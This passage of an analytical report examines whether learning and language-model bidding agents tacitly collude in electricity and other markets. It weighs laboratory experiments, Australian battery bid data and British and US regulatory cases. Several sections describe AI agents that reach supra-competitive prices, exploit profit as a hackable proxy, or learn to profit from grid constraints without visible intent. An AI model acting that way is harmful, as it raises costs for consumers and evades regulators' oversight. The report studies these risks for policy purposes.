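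More advanced learners, including one built from a pair of neural networks, did not reach the high profits. The neural-network learner consistently outperformed Q-learning, so an owner would have a reason to switch to it. It finds the profitable undercutting that Q-learning missed, which benefits consumers, whereas stronger learners did more damage on the simulated highway.

The retaliation test is also disputed. Using a simplified version with only two prices, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that a substantial share of the high prices did not depend on collusive strategies. They also showed that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. They conclude that this form of Q-learning gives no reason for alarm, though they think somebody could build an algorithm that does.

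Calvano and colleagues have some evidence of retaliation. When they forced only a small price cut, both firms cut prices further before recovering, which would be odd if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The extra profit also largely vanished without memory or foresight. It seems that some of their trained pairs did retaliate, and that their test cannot show how many.

It is much less certain that other learning methods would also keep prices high. Den Boer and colleagues point out that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found competitive prices when programs also updated their scores for actions they had not taken. This matters for electricity because a trader can often work out roughly what a different bid would have earned.

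The line between real and apparent collusion may be in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that two pricing strategies can be best replies to each other, contain no explicit threats, and still lead to near-monopoly prices.

### Four generators on a congested network

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) extends these tests to a market with a physical network. Four generators serve seven locations, or *buses*, joined by lines of limited capacity. Each generator's learning agent sets one number, which determines how steeply the generator's asking price rises above its true cost as it produces more. After each round, the agent is told its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other bids.

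The agents trained in 18 versions of this market, which differed in demand, in how similar the generators' costs were, and in whether the line limits applied. Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level without the limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

The generators' capacities explain much of this. Together the four can produce 157 MW, and demand never exceeds 96 MW. If the lines had no limits, any three generators could meet all the demand, so no single one could dictate the price. When a line is full, customers behind it may depend on one particular generator, which can then charge more without cooperation from the others.

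To separate this ordinary market power from tacit collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked the three most suspicious cases and applied three tests:

- **Punishment:** they forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit and checked whether the others lowered their bids, hurt its profit and later went back to their old bids.
- **Memory and foresight:** they retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit.
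- **Short-term gain:** they let the agents take turns choosing the most profitable immediate bid, and checked whether the first to deviate gained at first and later earned less than before.

| Case, all with line limits | Punishment | Memory and foresight | Short-term gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Passed, but one rival hardly reacted | Passed | Passed |
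| Medium demand, large cost differences | Failed | Failed | Failed |

"Passed" means the behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion. Prices were also high in the case that failed all three tests, but Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to the network.

The passes on the memory and foresight tests are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. Short-sighted agents were expected to bid more competitively, but they did not do so consistently. They did, however, stop punishing agents that deviated. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as a sign of collusion, while acknowledging that network market power partly explains the high bids. But if agents that cannot retaliate bid about as high as agents that can, it is hard to say how much retaliation adds to bills.

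The agents were also not fully independent during training. The part of each agent that evaluated its actions could use joint information about the market, which real competitors would not share. Once trained, each agent bid using only its own information.

### Charging hubs and the meaning of 0.45

Car charging is a market closer to the customer. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion in Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Price Competition* (Paudel and Das, 2024) simulates two identical charging hubs at a road junction in Tampa, Florida. Each has 150 fast chargers and a battery, buys power at real wholesale prices, and uses a neural network to set its hourly price. Drivers go to the cheaper hub if it has room. If only the more expensive hub has room, some drivers leave without charging.

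Over 32 test days, the median collusion index was 0.45. With other pairings of learning algorithms and networks, medians went as low as 0.18. When drivers never left without charging, the index rose to 0.6.

Paudel and Das use the same formula as Calvano and colleagues, but set zero at the profit hubs would make by selling power at cost, instead of the profit of competitors in a Nash equilibrium. In the battery example, two operators who do not coordinate earn £1,600 each, out of a possible £1,800. They score zero on the original index and 0.89 on this one. Two hubs with a limited number of chargers could probably earn something above cost without colluding, so the 0.45 mixes tacit collusion with ordinary market power in unknown proportions. Paudel and Das call it a low to moderate level of collusion and compare it directly with the 0.7 from the earlier work, but the two figures are not comparable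 because their zero points differ. They also did not test for retaliation.

The hubs charged more with the learning algorithm that explores more thoroughly, and Paudel and Das suggest that better exploration may be the reason. This counts against the idea that high prices come from too little exploration, but it does not refute Abada and colleagues, because the markets differ. It does mean that better software can't be relied on to bring prices down.

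### Language models as bidders

Language-model agents enter a market with some prior knowledge of bargaining. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini as a bidder in a simulated local auction between ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. Outside the auction, sellers could get 10 cents per kWh from the utility, and buyers could buy from it at 20 cents. In each of 100 daily rounds, the model received its last ten bids and rewards and had to recommend a price that would maximise its gain over future rounds.

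The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium of 15 cents. They think sellers take each successful sale as a sign that they can ask for slightly more, and buyers accept because the alternative is 20 cents.

That explanation is incomplete, because buyers could push prices down just as hard, knowing that sellers' alternative is 10 cents. Supply and demand were equal, so the market favoured neither side, and the drift probably reflects how this model bids as a buyer and as a seller. The 15-cent benchmark is also weak, because if everybody in a balanced auction like this one bids the same price, anywhere between 10 and 20 cents, nobody can gain by changing their own bid alone. A much simpler learner, which only tracked the average reward of each price, settled at about 16.5 cents.

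The language models in the experiment steadily raised the price from 15 to 18 cents per kWh, but the experiment does not show that the sellers coordinated. The volume traded stayed high, so the increase transferred 3 cents per kWh from buyers to sellers and wasted no energy.

Outside electricity, the evidence is stronger. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices for a few competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. In the repeated auctions in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models colluded when there were few bidders and competed when there were more.

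### Would it happen in a real market?

The biggest obstacle for the older methods is the time they take to learn. With typical settings, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed about 850,000 periods for their behaviour to stabilise, which is 48 years at one decision per half-hour. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents trained for 100,000 rounds, or nearly six years of half-hours, in a market where demand and costs never changed. A real market would have gained new batteries, power lines and rules long before either training run finished.

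A firm would train its software in a simulator first, and it is doubtful how much of the learned behaviour would survive the move to the market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, but it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues cite other work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market. This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, since the price in the solar auction moved within 100 rounds.

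In most of these experiments, every competitor also uses the same algorithm, which should make coordination easier. Prices at the charging hubs were lower when one hub used a different learning method. But identical software is plausible in electricity, where several owners may buy their bidding software from one supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) looks for the effect of shared algorithms in actual bids.

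A market with few rivals is also less artificial than it seems. Britain has so many battery units that tacit collusion across the whole country looks implausible, but only a handful may be able to help behind a full line. The seven-bus results suggest that these are the places to watch for collusion, although a single firm can also raise prices there on its own.

The experiments show that learning agents can reach high prices in small, stable markets without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in a real electricity market or whether coordination would be the cause.

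### The owner gets what the owner asked for

When the two battery operators go from 40 MWh each to 30, their combined profit rises by £400 a day and the daily saving in generation cost falls by £1,000. Profit is therefore a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The owner of a building controller that leaves a crowded room too hot would want the reward corrected, but neither battery operator has a reason to look for a fault, because the software has raised profit as intended.

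Profit works as a proxy for cheap supply only while rivals undercut one another, and a profit objective does not require an agent to keep competing. Having the agent maximise someone else's profit does not necessarily help. In the early version of Abada and Lambin's model, the programs maximised the benefit to the households whose batteries they ran. A company using such software could truthfully tell its customers that it was working for them, while other households paid more for electricity.

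Much the same is true if the high prices are an accident of poor learning. In the example of the two programs stuck at 30 MWh, each owner earns £1,800 when £2,000 was available, so the software has not maximised profit. But if both programs had learned properly, they would have settled at 40 MWh and each owner would have earned £1,600. Each owner is therefore £200 a day better off because of the mistake, and only the customers, who cannot see the software, have a reason to complain.

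## Market data on Australian batteries that share bidding software

Australia is a good place to study this behaviour outside the laboratory because the market operator publishes every large battery's bids, and a few companies supply much of the software that writes them. Nicolas Eschenbaum used this data in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* and found that batteries sometimes give up profit when taking it would hurt other firms' batteries that run on the same software.

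### Ten price bands and 288 auctions a day

The National Electricity Market (NEM) serves Australia's eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs an auction in each NEM region every five minutes. AEMO accepts the cheapest offers that the network can carry, and the last offer it needs sets the price for the whole region.

Each generator spreads its capacity over ten price bands. A battery has ten bands for discharging and another ten for charging. The owner must fix the band prices by 12:30 pm the day before, but can move capacity between bands until just before each auction. Each such change is called a *rebid*, and the owner must give a brief, verifiable reason for it.

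For example, a 100 MW battery might offer 60 MW at A$90 per MWh and 40 MW at A$300. If the price settles at A$150, the battery discharges at 60 MW and keeps the rest of its energy. If the owner then learns that prices will probably fall later, it can rebid to move the other 40 MW into the A$90 band for the next auction.

A trading day has 288 auctions, and in each one a battery can also sell ten kinds of frequency service. In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly of the electricity retailer Flow Power says every large battery in the NEM uses some form of bidding platform, because the alternative is a large team of traders.

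The battery's owner gives the software settings such as limits on wear, contract commitments and how much risk to take. The software then forecasts prices, calculates the bids and submits them. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, by staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, describes one of these products, Fluence's Mosaic. Mosaic forecasts prices with machine learning and then calculates the best bids from the forecast. It is therefore an optimiser with a learned forecast, unlike the algorithms in the laboratory experiments, which learn by trial and error.

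### Two suppliers and many owners

Eschenbaum studied 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Company filings, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software linked 42 of them to a provider:

| Bidding software | Batteries | Capacity | Share of capacity with a known provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autobidder | 14 | 2,320 MW | 35% |
| Fluence Mosaic | 10 | 2,190 MW | 33% |
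| Nine others | 18 | 2,130 MW | 32% |

Some of these links are probable rather than confirmed, and the data do not show whether a battery changed provider.

Shares are higher within single regions, and these regional shares matter more because each region has its own price. Fluence has 63 percent of the known capacity in New South Wales, while Tesla has 59 percent in Queensland and 57 percent in Victoria. South Australia is more mixed.

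Competition authorities usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. A market with four owners, each holding a quarter of the capacity, scores 2,500. If three of them use the same bidding software and the fourth uses another, the score by software provider is 75² + 25², or 6,250. In Queensland and Victoria, battery capacity is more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner.

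### Bids that move together

On 1 July 2025, AEMO began publishing the total energy stored in each region's batteries, along with each battery's level on the previous trading day. Eschenbaum calculated the correlation between pairs of batteries before and after this reform, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Pair of batteries | Price level of discharge bids, before → after | Timing of rebids, before → after |
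|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.369 → 0.371 | 0.216 → 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.221 → 0.178 | 0.196 → 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.271 → 0.226 | 0.044 → 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.217 → 0.180 | 0.050 → 0.035 |

Batteries with the same software clearly rebid at similar times, and did so more after the reform. The result for bid levels is less clear, because the correlation between same-software batteries in the same region hardly changed. The gap between these pairs and the others widened because the others' bids became less correlated. The comparison covers three months before the reform and eight months after it, so something else that affected the pairs could have contributed.

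Two batteries that rely on the same forecast will sensibly bid alike, so bids that move together are not evidence of collusion. They can still cost customers money. In a simplified model, Eschenbaum shows that when fewer providers control the bids, the average price stays the same but prices follow scarcity more closely, so customers pay the highest prices when they use the most electricity.

The reform also made the bids more efficient. In a random sample of altered bids, Eschenbaum found that the owner could have earned at least A$1 more by moving energy between price bands in 21.7 percent of cases before the reform. That share fell to 8.8 percent afterwards.

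### Testing whose profit counts

To distinguish shared information from shared interests, Eschenbaum tested whether batteries give up profit for one another. The test has four steps:

1. **Value the stored energy.** A battery that turns down A$150 at 18:00 may be waiting for A$200 at 19:00. The first step estimates what a stored MWh is worth at each moment, working backwards from 22:00 and using market conditions over the previous 90 days.
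2. **Alter one bid.** Some of the capacity that the battery offered just above the market price moves down to the band where the market cleared. The battery then sells more.
3. **Reclear the market.** An open-source copy of AEMO's auction software recalculates the result with everybody else's bids unchanged. The copy's median error against the real price was 5 cents per MWh.
4. **Compare profits.** The new result gives the change in profit for the battery's owner and for other firms' batteries on the same software, including any change in the value of the energy they still hold.

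If the original bid was sensible, the altered bid should not be an improvement on average:

owner's gain + λ × change in the other firms' profit ≤ 0

The number λ is the weight that the bidder gives to the other firms' profits. Suppose that changing a bid would earn the owner A$40 more but lower the price and cost the other firms A$50. Software that counts only its owner's profit (λ = 0) would change the bid. With λ = 1, the change is a net loss of A$10, so the software would keep the original bid. Any λ of at least 0.8 (40/50) would be consistent with the original bid.

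Eschenbaum applied this test to 49,481 altered bids from 19 batteries between 16:00 and 22:00, when batteries have the most influence on prices. The estimate of λ is the value that gives the smallest sum of squared unexplained profits.

The result depended on the provider's share of *near-margin* capacity, meaning battery capacity offered within one price band of the market price. Between about 30 and 70 percent, λ was close to 1 for both Tesla and Fluence. Below 30 percent, the other firms' profits explained almost nothing, although there was enough data to detect an effect. Above 70 percent, one owner usually dominated the provider's capacity, which left too few cases to test.

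These shares exclude gas and hydro plants, so a provider with 30 percent of near-margin battery capacity has a smaller share of all the capacity that competes to set the price.

### How strong the evidence is

The estimate of 1 is less informative than it seems. Selling more nearly always lowers the price, which hurts the other batteries. Increasing λ therefore reduces nearly every unexplained profit, whatever the real reason for the restraint, and this pushes the estimate towards its maximum. Even at that maximum, total unexplained profit falls by no more than roughly 30 percent, so most of it must come from something else, such as errors in the estimates.

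A more useful test is whether rivals on the same software explain the restraint better than other rivals do. Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from nearby batteries with different owners and different software, each matched to the same-software group in number of batteries and installed capacity. No placebo group explained the restraint as well as the same-software group.

This is the best evidence in the study, but it may have a weakness. A lower price reduces a battery's revenue only on the power it is selling at that moment, which can be far below its installed capacity. Batteries with the same software bid alike, so they may sell at the same times. If so, the real group would lose more revenue than its placebos when the price fell, even if the software served each owner separately.

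Hidden costs could also explain the restraint, since the test leaves out owners' private contracts and some of their wear costs. Eschenbaum calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain the restraint equally well. The benchmark was about A$11 per MWh, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy when the assumptions were varied.

| Provider | Hidden cost needed, by range of near-margin share (A$ per MWh) |
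|---|---|
| Tesla | 16 and 59; no cost is large enough in the other two ranges |
| Fluence | 8, 11, 15 and 28 |

According to the paper's conclusion, the hidden cost exceeds the benchmark in every range. But for Fluence, the hidden cost is below the benchmark in one range and about equal to it in another, so the evidence against hidden costs is stronger for Tesla.

Hindsight is a less likely explanation. The test uses the actual price, which no bidder could know in advance, so errors from hindsight should be largest for bids made long before the auction. Eschenbaum instead found that the effect was concentrated in rebids made in the last fifteen minutes and disappeared for bids made more than an hour ahead.

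### A small cost so far

The most profitable change for a single owner would have lowered the regional price by a median of $1.28 per MWh and an average of $2.70, and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases. Eschenbaum multiplied these price differences by demand and estimated that the restraint cost consumers $5.5 million a year, with $3.1 million from batteries using Tesla's software and $2.4 million from those using Fluence's.

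The paper gives these amounts with a plain dollar sign, but they come from AEMO's prices, which are in Australian dollars. The annual cost is therefore about US$3.8 million at mid-2026 exchange rates.

The A$5.5 million is roughly 0.04 percent of the whole market's annual cost, which would be about A$14 billion at the following demand and price levels. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026) puts average demand at 21,700 MW, and Energy-Storage.News' *Australia's battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting* puts the average price in the first quarter of 2026 at A$73 per MWh.

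Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it is based on changing one battery's bids at a time, whereas full coordination would hold back more capacity. The cost should also grow with the battery fleet if the providers keep their shares of it. But the estimate could also be too high, because a battery that sells more at 18:00 has less left to sell at 19:00, and the higher price at 19:00 would offset some of the saving. Settling this would require a model of the full market equilibrium, in which every bidder can respond and stored energy carries over from one auction to the next.

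### How software could hold back by accident

The study's market data do not show how the software makes its decisions. Someone may have programmed it to take other customers' profits into account, or the restraint may come from owners' settings or an unnoticed modelling mistake.

In a hypothetical example of how such a mistake could happen, three batteries with different owners use the same software, and each is selling 100 MW. If any one of them sells 1 MW more, the price falls by 1 cent per MWh. The lower price costs that battery's owner A$1 an hour on the power it was already selling, and costs the three owners A$3 an hour in total.

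Suppose the software estimates this price effect from past data. The three batteries have usually changed their output together, so whenever one added 1 MW, the price fell by 3 cents. If the software attributes the whole fall to that one battery, it will calculate a loss of A$3 for the battery's owner. It will then withhold output exactly as if it were maximising the profit of all three.

There is no evidence that either product works this way. But λ = 1 could arise even if the provider wanted to serve each owner separately and never shared one customer's plans with another. The owners would have little reason to complain, as in the case of the two programs stuck at 30 MWh.

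The study's main text includes no comment from Tesla or Fluence. Fluence has defended bidding software in general, arguing that it helps new firms enter the market and that batteries need to rebid often, but these arguments do not address the study's test.

### The Commission's warning

AEMC staff had raised the possibility that algorithms could collude before Eschenbaum's study. Renew Economy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that they completed their paper in 2024 but the Commission published it more than a year later. The paper is internal staff research rather than a formal position.

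The staff argue that the NEM is unusually vulnerable. In 2023 its ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80 percent of the electricity. Since 2021, bidders have competed 288 times a day instead of 48, which gives software more chances to learn how rivals respond. Commercial services also turn AEMO's published data into something close to a live view of rivals' expected output. If several bidders each moved a small share of their capacity into higher price bands, the price could rise for all of them, and a bidder that did this alone would lose little.

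Contracts weaken this incentive. A generator that has already sold 90 of its 100 MW at a fixed price gains from a higher market price on only 10 MW. AEMC staff expect this protection to fade, because new contracts would reflect the higher prices.

They offer no evidence of collusion in the NEM. They rely instead on laboratory results, such as those of Calvano and colleagues, and on evidence from other industries. In one study they cite, average margins at German petrol stations rose by 9 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

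Another of their examples is weaker. One bookseller's program set its price at 1.27 times its competitors' average, and another's set its price at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, until a biology textbook was listed at US$23 million. This was a coordination failure between two fixed rules, and neither seller would profit from a price nobody would pay.

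The AEMC staff also advised against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. AEMO published such information under its July 2025 reform. Eschenbaum's results suggest that publishing it had both the benefit supporters wanted and the side effect the staff feared.

### The case for auto-bidders

Kelly argues that the warning overlooks how the software has increased competition. Running a power station in the NEM used to require an expensive trading team, which favoured large companies. Bidding software lets a new owner operate a battery without one, and each new owner takes business from the established generators. The Australian Energy Regulator's latest market review gives this argument some support. It found that growth in renewables and batteries eased pressure on the wholesale market in 2025, according to *One market into many* (Heynes, 2026).

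New batteries do not always bring new competitors, however. Renew Economy points out that the established utilities own or control many of them.

Kelly also gives several reasons to doubt that tacit collusion would happen. Battery owners have different aims, since some also run power stations or sell to households. An owner can profit by not going along with the others. The providers also do not want to sell software that breaks the law.

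Eschenbaum's results count against the second reason. In the cases that account for them, the battery did not sell more even though doing so would have earned its owner money.

Kelly says the owner "still holds the pen", while Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software because the calculations are so complex. Neither side has measured how often owners change or reject the software's bids, and records of this would help settle the disagreement.

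The law is also less clear than Kelly suggests. The AEMC staff cite a 2021 legal analysis arguing that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the NEM. No court has ruled on the question. The AER plans to monitor changes in bidding and rebidding.

Both sides could be right about competition, because software can bring new owners into the market while a few providers write their bids. A merger review based only on ownership would show the new owners but not the concentration of bidding among those providers.

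### Battery revenue in two winters

WattClarity's *Battery Storage* summarises an analysis by Franz David Schaefer, in which incumbent batteries' revenue fell 85 percent, from $85.4 million in winter 2025 to $13.2 million in winter 2026. If the batteries had been coordinating effectively, their revenue should have held up as the fleet grew. Batteries also moved capacity out of bids that would be accepted only during price spikes and into the price range where they compete with one another.

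The summary does not explain the calculation or whether revenue means sales alone or sales minus the cost of charging. "Incumbent" presumably means batteries that were already operating in 2025. If so, the figure concerns competition among batteries and does not measure the market power of coal and gas companies.

Modo Energy (2026) also found a large fall, with battery revenue 91 percent lower in June 2026 than in June 2025. *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (Heynes, 2026) reports that the gap between the prices at which batteries buy and sell fell by 85 percent in a year, to A$51 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026.

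However, the fleet earned unusually high revenue in winter 2025. Its monthly revenue set a record in June, according to pv magazine Australia's *The state of charge* (2026), which attributes that quarter's volatile prices partly to high winter demand, transmission outages and very low wind.

Modo Energy attributes weak battery revenue in June 2026 to a glut of batteries and an emerging El Niño. AEMO reports that milder weather and home batteries moved demand away from the evening peak, and Parkinson (2026), in *Bit of a bloodbath*, adds that coal plants stayed open longer than planned. These changes overlapped, so without an estimate of each one's effect, the fall in revenue doesn't measure how much more strongly batteries now compete.

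The collapse in the gap between buying and selling prices also doesn't contradict Eschenbaum, whose data end in February 2026. Restraint that raises prices by a dollar or two could easily persist while that gap shrinks by nearly A$300. But the collapse makes it unlikely that the batteries were coordinating well enough to protect their profits.

Customers have benefited less than the fall in battery revenue might suggest. Average wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were 47 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026), partly for the same reasons that battery revenue fell. But batteries also raise prices when they charge. *Batteries start to drive up midday prices* (Leitch, 2026) found that midday prices had risen from around zero to A$25–30 per MWh in the 30 days to late October, which outweighed the fall in evening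 peak prices.

Coordination between batteries should lower midday prices, because they would buy less to keep their own costs down, like the two operators who cut back from 40 to 30 MWh. Another of Schaefer's analyses for WattClarity finds that batteries may instead be bidding up the price of their own charging. Eschenbaum tested only offers to sell, so batteries using the same software might compete less when selling in the evening and still compete hard for cheap solar power at noon.

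## Regulators' cases of payments earned without helping the grid

Eschenbaum had to infer the reasons for the Australian batteries' bids from market data. Regulators can also demand emails and internal records, so their cases sometimes show who made which decisions and why. But the British practice that has drawn the most attention is lawful.

### Selling the same energy again and again

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, calls the practice *repetitive re-trading*. It happens behind a transmission constraint, a limit on how much power can flow into or out of part of the network. A storage operator sells energy that the network cannot carry, NESO cancels the delivery, and the operator sells the same energy again for later in the day.

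Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) follows a 50 MW battery that holds 100 MWh and plans to discharge from 06:00:

1. NESO turns down the battery's 06:00 export. The battery still holds that energy, so its software sells it again for 08:00.
2. NESO turns down the 06:30 export, and the software sells that energy again for 08:30.
3. NESO turns down the 07:00 export. This time the price forecast for the rest of the morning favours a different choice, so the software cancels a charge it had planned for 14:30.
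4. The pattern continues until the constraint ends. Meanwhile the battery stays nearly full.

Wind farms and gas plants can't do this, because turning them down now does not give them more to sell later.

As in the earlier worked example, the battery often pays NESO to be turned down. Suppose it sells at £80 per MWh, pays NESO £70 to cancel, and sells again at £75. It ends up with £85, which is £5 more than the original sale. NESO collects the £70 but might have to pay a gas plant south of the constraint £110 to generate instead, so it loses £40. With 25 MWh in each half-hour, three rounds earn the battery an extra £375 and cost NESO £3,000, which NESO recovers from electricity customers.

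Most of the money therefore goes to the replacement generators. Critchley (2026) reports in *UK* that the trade union Prospect calls the arrangement a cash cow for private investors. In this example, though, confiscating the battery's entire gain would recover only an eighth of the cost.

### What re-trading costs

NESO estimates that re-trading by storage added about £64 million to balancing costs in the financial year 2024/25 and £99 million in 2025/26. It counts a half-hour as re-trading if the unit was due to export, NESO turned it down for network reasons, and the operator had increased its planned export for that half-hour within 12 hours of an earlier instruction to turn down. (The £136.3 million figure given earlier is larger partly because it also covers units other than storage.)

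This method can err in both directions. If an operator raised its planned export because the price forecast changed, NESO would still attribute the increase to the earlier instruction. The method also misses energy that the operator resells more than 12 hours later, and re-trading that begins when NESO tells a battery to charge. It uses an average price for the replacement energy. Ofgem treats the result as a guide to the order of magnitude.

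NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026) gives a range of £58.2 million to £97.9 million for the calendar year 2025, or between 2 and 3 percent of the £2.99 billion NESO spent on balancing that year.

Batteries caused only a small part of the cost. About 80 percent of it over the two years came from pumped storage, older hydroelectric plants that pump water uphill when power is cheap. But the battery part has grown from £90,000 in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026.

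Batteries re-trade to meet ancillary service contracts as well as for profit. Some of these contracts require the battery to keep room for more energy, and the operator faces charges if the battery is too full to deliver the service. When NESO cancels a discharge, the battery stays full, so the operator has to schedule another. NESO is then paying for a service while blocking the discharge that would make it possible. Batteries with ancillary service contracts accounted for 77 percent of the battery part, but this figure does not show how often the problem occurs, because a battery with a contract may also re-trade for profit.

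### What the law allows

Ofgem considers re-trading a consequence of the market's design, because operators are supposed to respond to the national price. Re-trading is another example of the pricing gap, which would remain even if every operator followed the rules.

Three rules limit how far an operator can go:

- **Honest schedules.** An operator must notify NESO of its best estimate of what the unit will do. It may not announce an export that it does not intend to make or lacks the energy for.
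- **No deliberate worsening of a constraint.** An operator may not schedule an export that would otherwise lose money in order to profit from being turned down.
- **No excessive profit from a constraint.** Bids must reflect what the operator expects to gain by keeping the energy. Some profit is allowed, but the total should not be much higher than it would be without the constraint. An operator that NESO turns down very often should therefore take little or no profit each time.

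The second rule is the difficult one for software to follow. Ofgem reports that batteries generally rely on algorithms for pricing and dispatch, with traders involved to varying degrees. It warns operators to make sure these algorithms do not move exports into periods when a constraint makes curtailment more likely.

An ordinary optimiser could break this rule without anybody intending it to. The income it expects per MWh from an export at time t is

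p(t) + q(t) × g

where p(t) is the price, q(t) is the chance that NESO will turn the battery down, and g is the gain from being turned down, £5 in the example above. Suppose the price is £80 at 06:00, when there is no constraint, and £77 at 07:00, when the chance of being turned down is 80 percent. The 06:00 export is worth £80 and the 07:00 export is worth £77 + 0.8 × £5, or £81. The optimiser chooses 07:00, when the grid has no use for the energy.

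If the battery had offered NESO the full £75 it expected from selling again, g would be zero and the optimiser would choose 06:00. The limit on profit therefore also weakens the incentive to seek out constraints, but it does not stop re-trading, because an operator whose sale has been cancelled still has energy to sell.

A learned controller would be harder to check against the rule, which depends on what the operator intended. If its owner trained it on past revenue, it could learn that 07:00 pays well on windy days without having any variable for constraints, so its policy might contain no evidence of intent.

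### NESO's own short-sighted choice

NESO describes re-trading as "a rational response, not malicious behaviour", and part of the problem comes from its own control room, where staff generally choose the cheapest action for each half-hour. Suppose a wind farm behind the same constraint asks £30 per MWh to turn down. Replacement energy adds £110, bringing NESO's cost to £140, so the battery looks far cheaper at £40.

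But the battery will probably offer the same energy again two hours later. If NESO would otherwise have to turn the battery down four times, at a total cost of £160, turning down the wind farm once and letting the battery discharge would have been cheaper. The lowest cost in each half-hour is a proxy for the lowest total cost, and it fails here because the control room doesn't account for what the battery will do next.

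NESO considered 16 main options with the industry and in August 2026 proposed turning to storage last. Behind an export constraint, the control room would first turn down generators or increase demand, then reduce storage exports, and only then instruct storage to charge. NESO expects this to take three to six months to introduce and describes it as a short-term measure.

In the same example, the new order would be a mistake if the constraint lasted only an hour or two. NESO might then turn the battery down only once or twice, and wasting wind power would cost more. Constraints in Britain can last for days, so the right choice depends on a forecast of how long each one will last. NESO considered software to make this comparison case by case, but concluded that it could not yet forecast quickly and reliably enough.

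### Do the batteries save money overall?

The storage industry argues that NESO has counted the costs of re-trading but not the benefits. Modo Energy's *Constraints retrading* (2026) estimates that Scottish batteries saved consumers about £30 million between December 2024 and April 2026, after subtracting the cost of replacement energy. Modo calculates that the saving would fall to about £11 million if NESO stopped using the batteries behind constraints.

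Modo includes two benefits that NESO's estimate omits. Batteries sometimes charge on NESO's instruction during a constraint, storing wind power that would otherwise be wasted. Each time a battery sells energy in the wholesale market, it also lowers the price slightly for everyone. If an extra 25 MWh lowered the price by 5 pence per MWh on 15,000 MWh of sales, buyers would save £750, which is most of the £1,000 that the same half-hour of re-trading cost NESO in the example above.

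That £750 saving, however, does not show that the grid ran more efficiently. The battery's power never reached the buyers, so the sale did not reduce the cost of generating what they used. It lowered consumers' bills by moving £750 to them from other generators.

Modo's £30 million also covers only batteries, while pumped storage caused 78 percent of the replacement cost in its own figures. And Modo calls NESO's proposal a ban, although NESO could still turn storage down after running out of suitable generators.

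Modo's objection to the loss of charging is stronger. NESO expects storage to go on buying surplus wind power in the wholesale market. Modo replies that the national price is often too high for storage to do this, even when Scotland has a large surplus. It estimates that NESO's proposal would lose charging and other constraint relief worth about £68 million over 18 months, a figure that includes pumped storage. NESO has a variant that would keep the charging, but a battery that charges behind a constraint then has more energy to sell there, so some re-trading would continue.

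The Electricity Storage Network, a trade body, also opposes the proposal. According to Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), the network's members think NESO has not shown that the change would reduce costs, and fear it would waste more wind power. Among the longer-term options, they lean towards a *capacity reserve market*, in which NESO would pay storage in advance to be available during a constraint. While reserved, a battery would follow only NESO's instructions and could not resell its energy. Whether this would be cheaper depends on how much operators charge for giving up their other trades.

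### A battery that left when prices rose

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in most of the United States, has brought several cases alleging that battery owners in California broke rules.

Terra-Gen owned a 65 MW battery system beside a wind farm near Los Angeles. The company sold a service called *regulation down*, in which the California system operator, CAISO, takes control of the battery and charges it when the grid has too much power. CAISO pays for the battery's availability, but the owner has to buy the energy at the current price.

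That can be expensive. Suppose the owner earns $650 for an hour of availability, and CAISO then has the battery charge 20 MWh at $500 per MWh. The energy costs $10,000. If it is worth only $2,000 later, the owner loses $7,350 even after the $650 payment. Dropping out is much cheaper if it costs $1,000 in lost fees and charges.

FERC's enforcement staff found that Terra-Gen did this when prices were high, either by claiming outages without good reason or by disconnecting the batteries from CAISO's automatic control. According to Utility Dive, this went on for 262 hours between July 2020 and April 2022. The batteries stayed connected when CAISO wanted them to sell power. Terra-Gen paid charges for being unavailable and still made $681,007.

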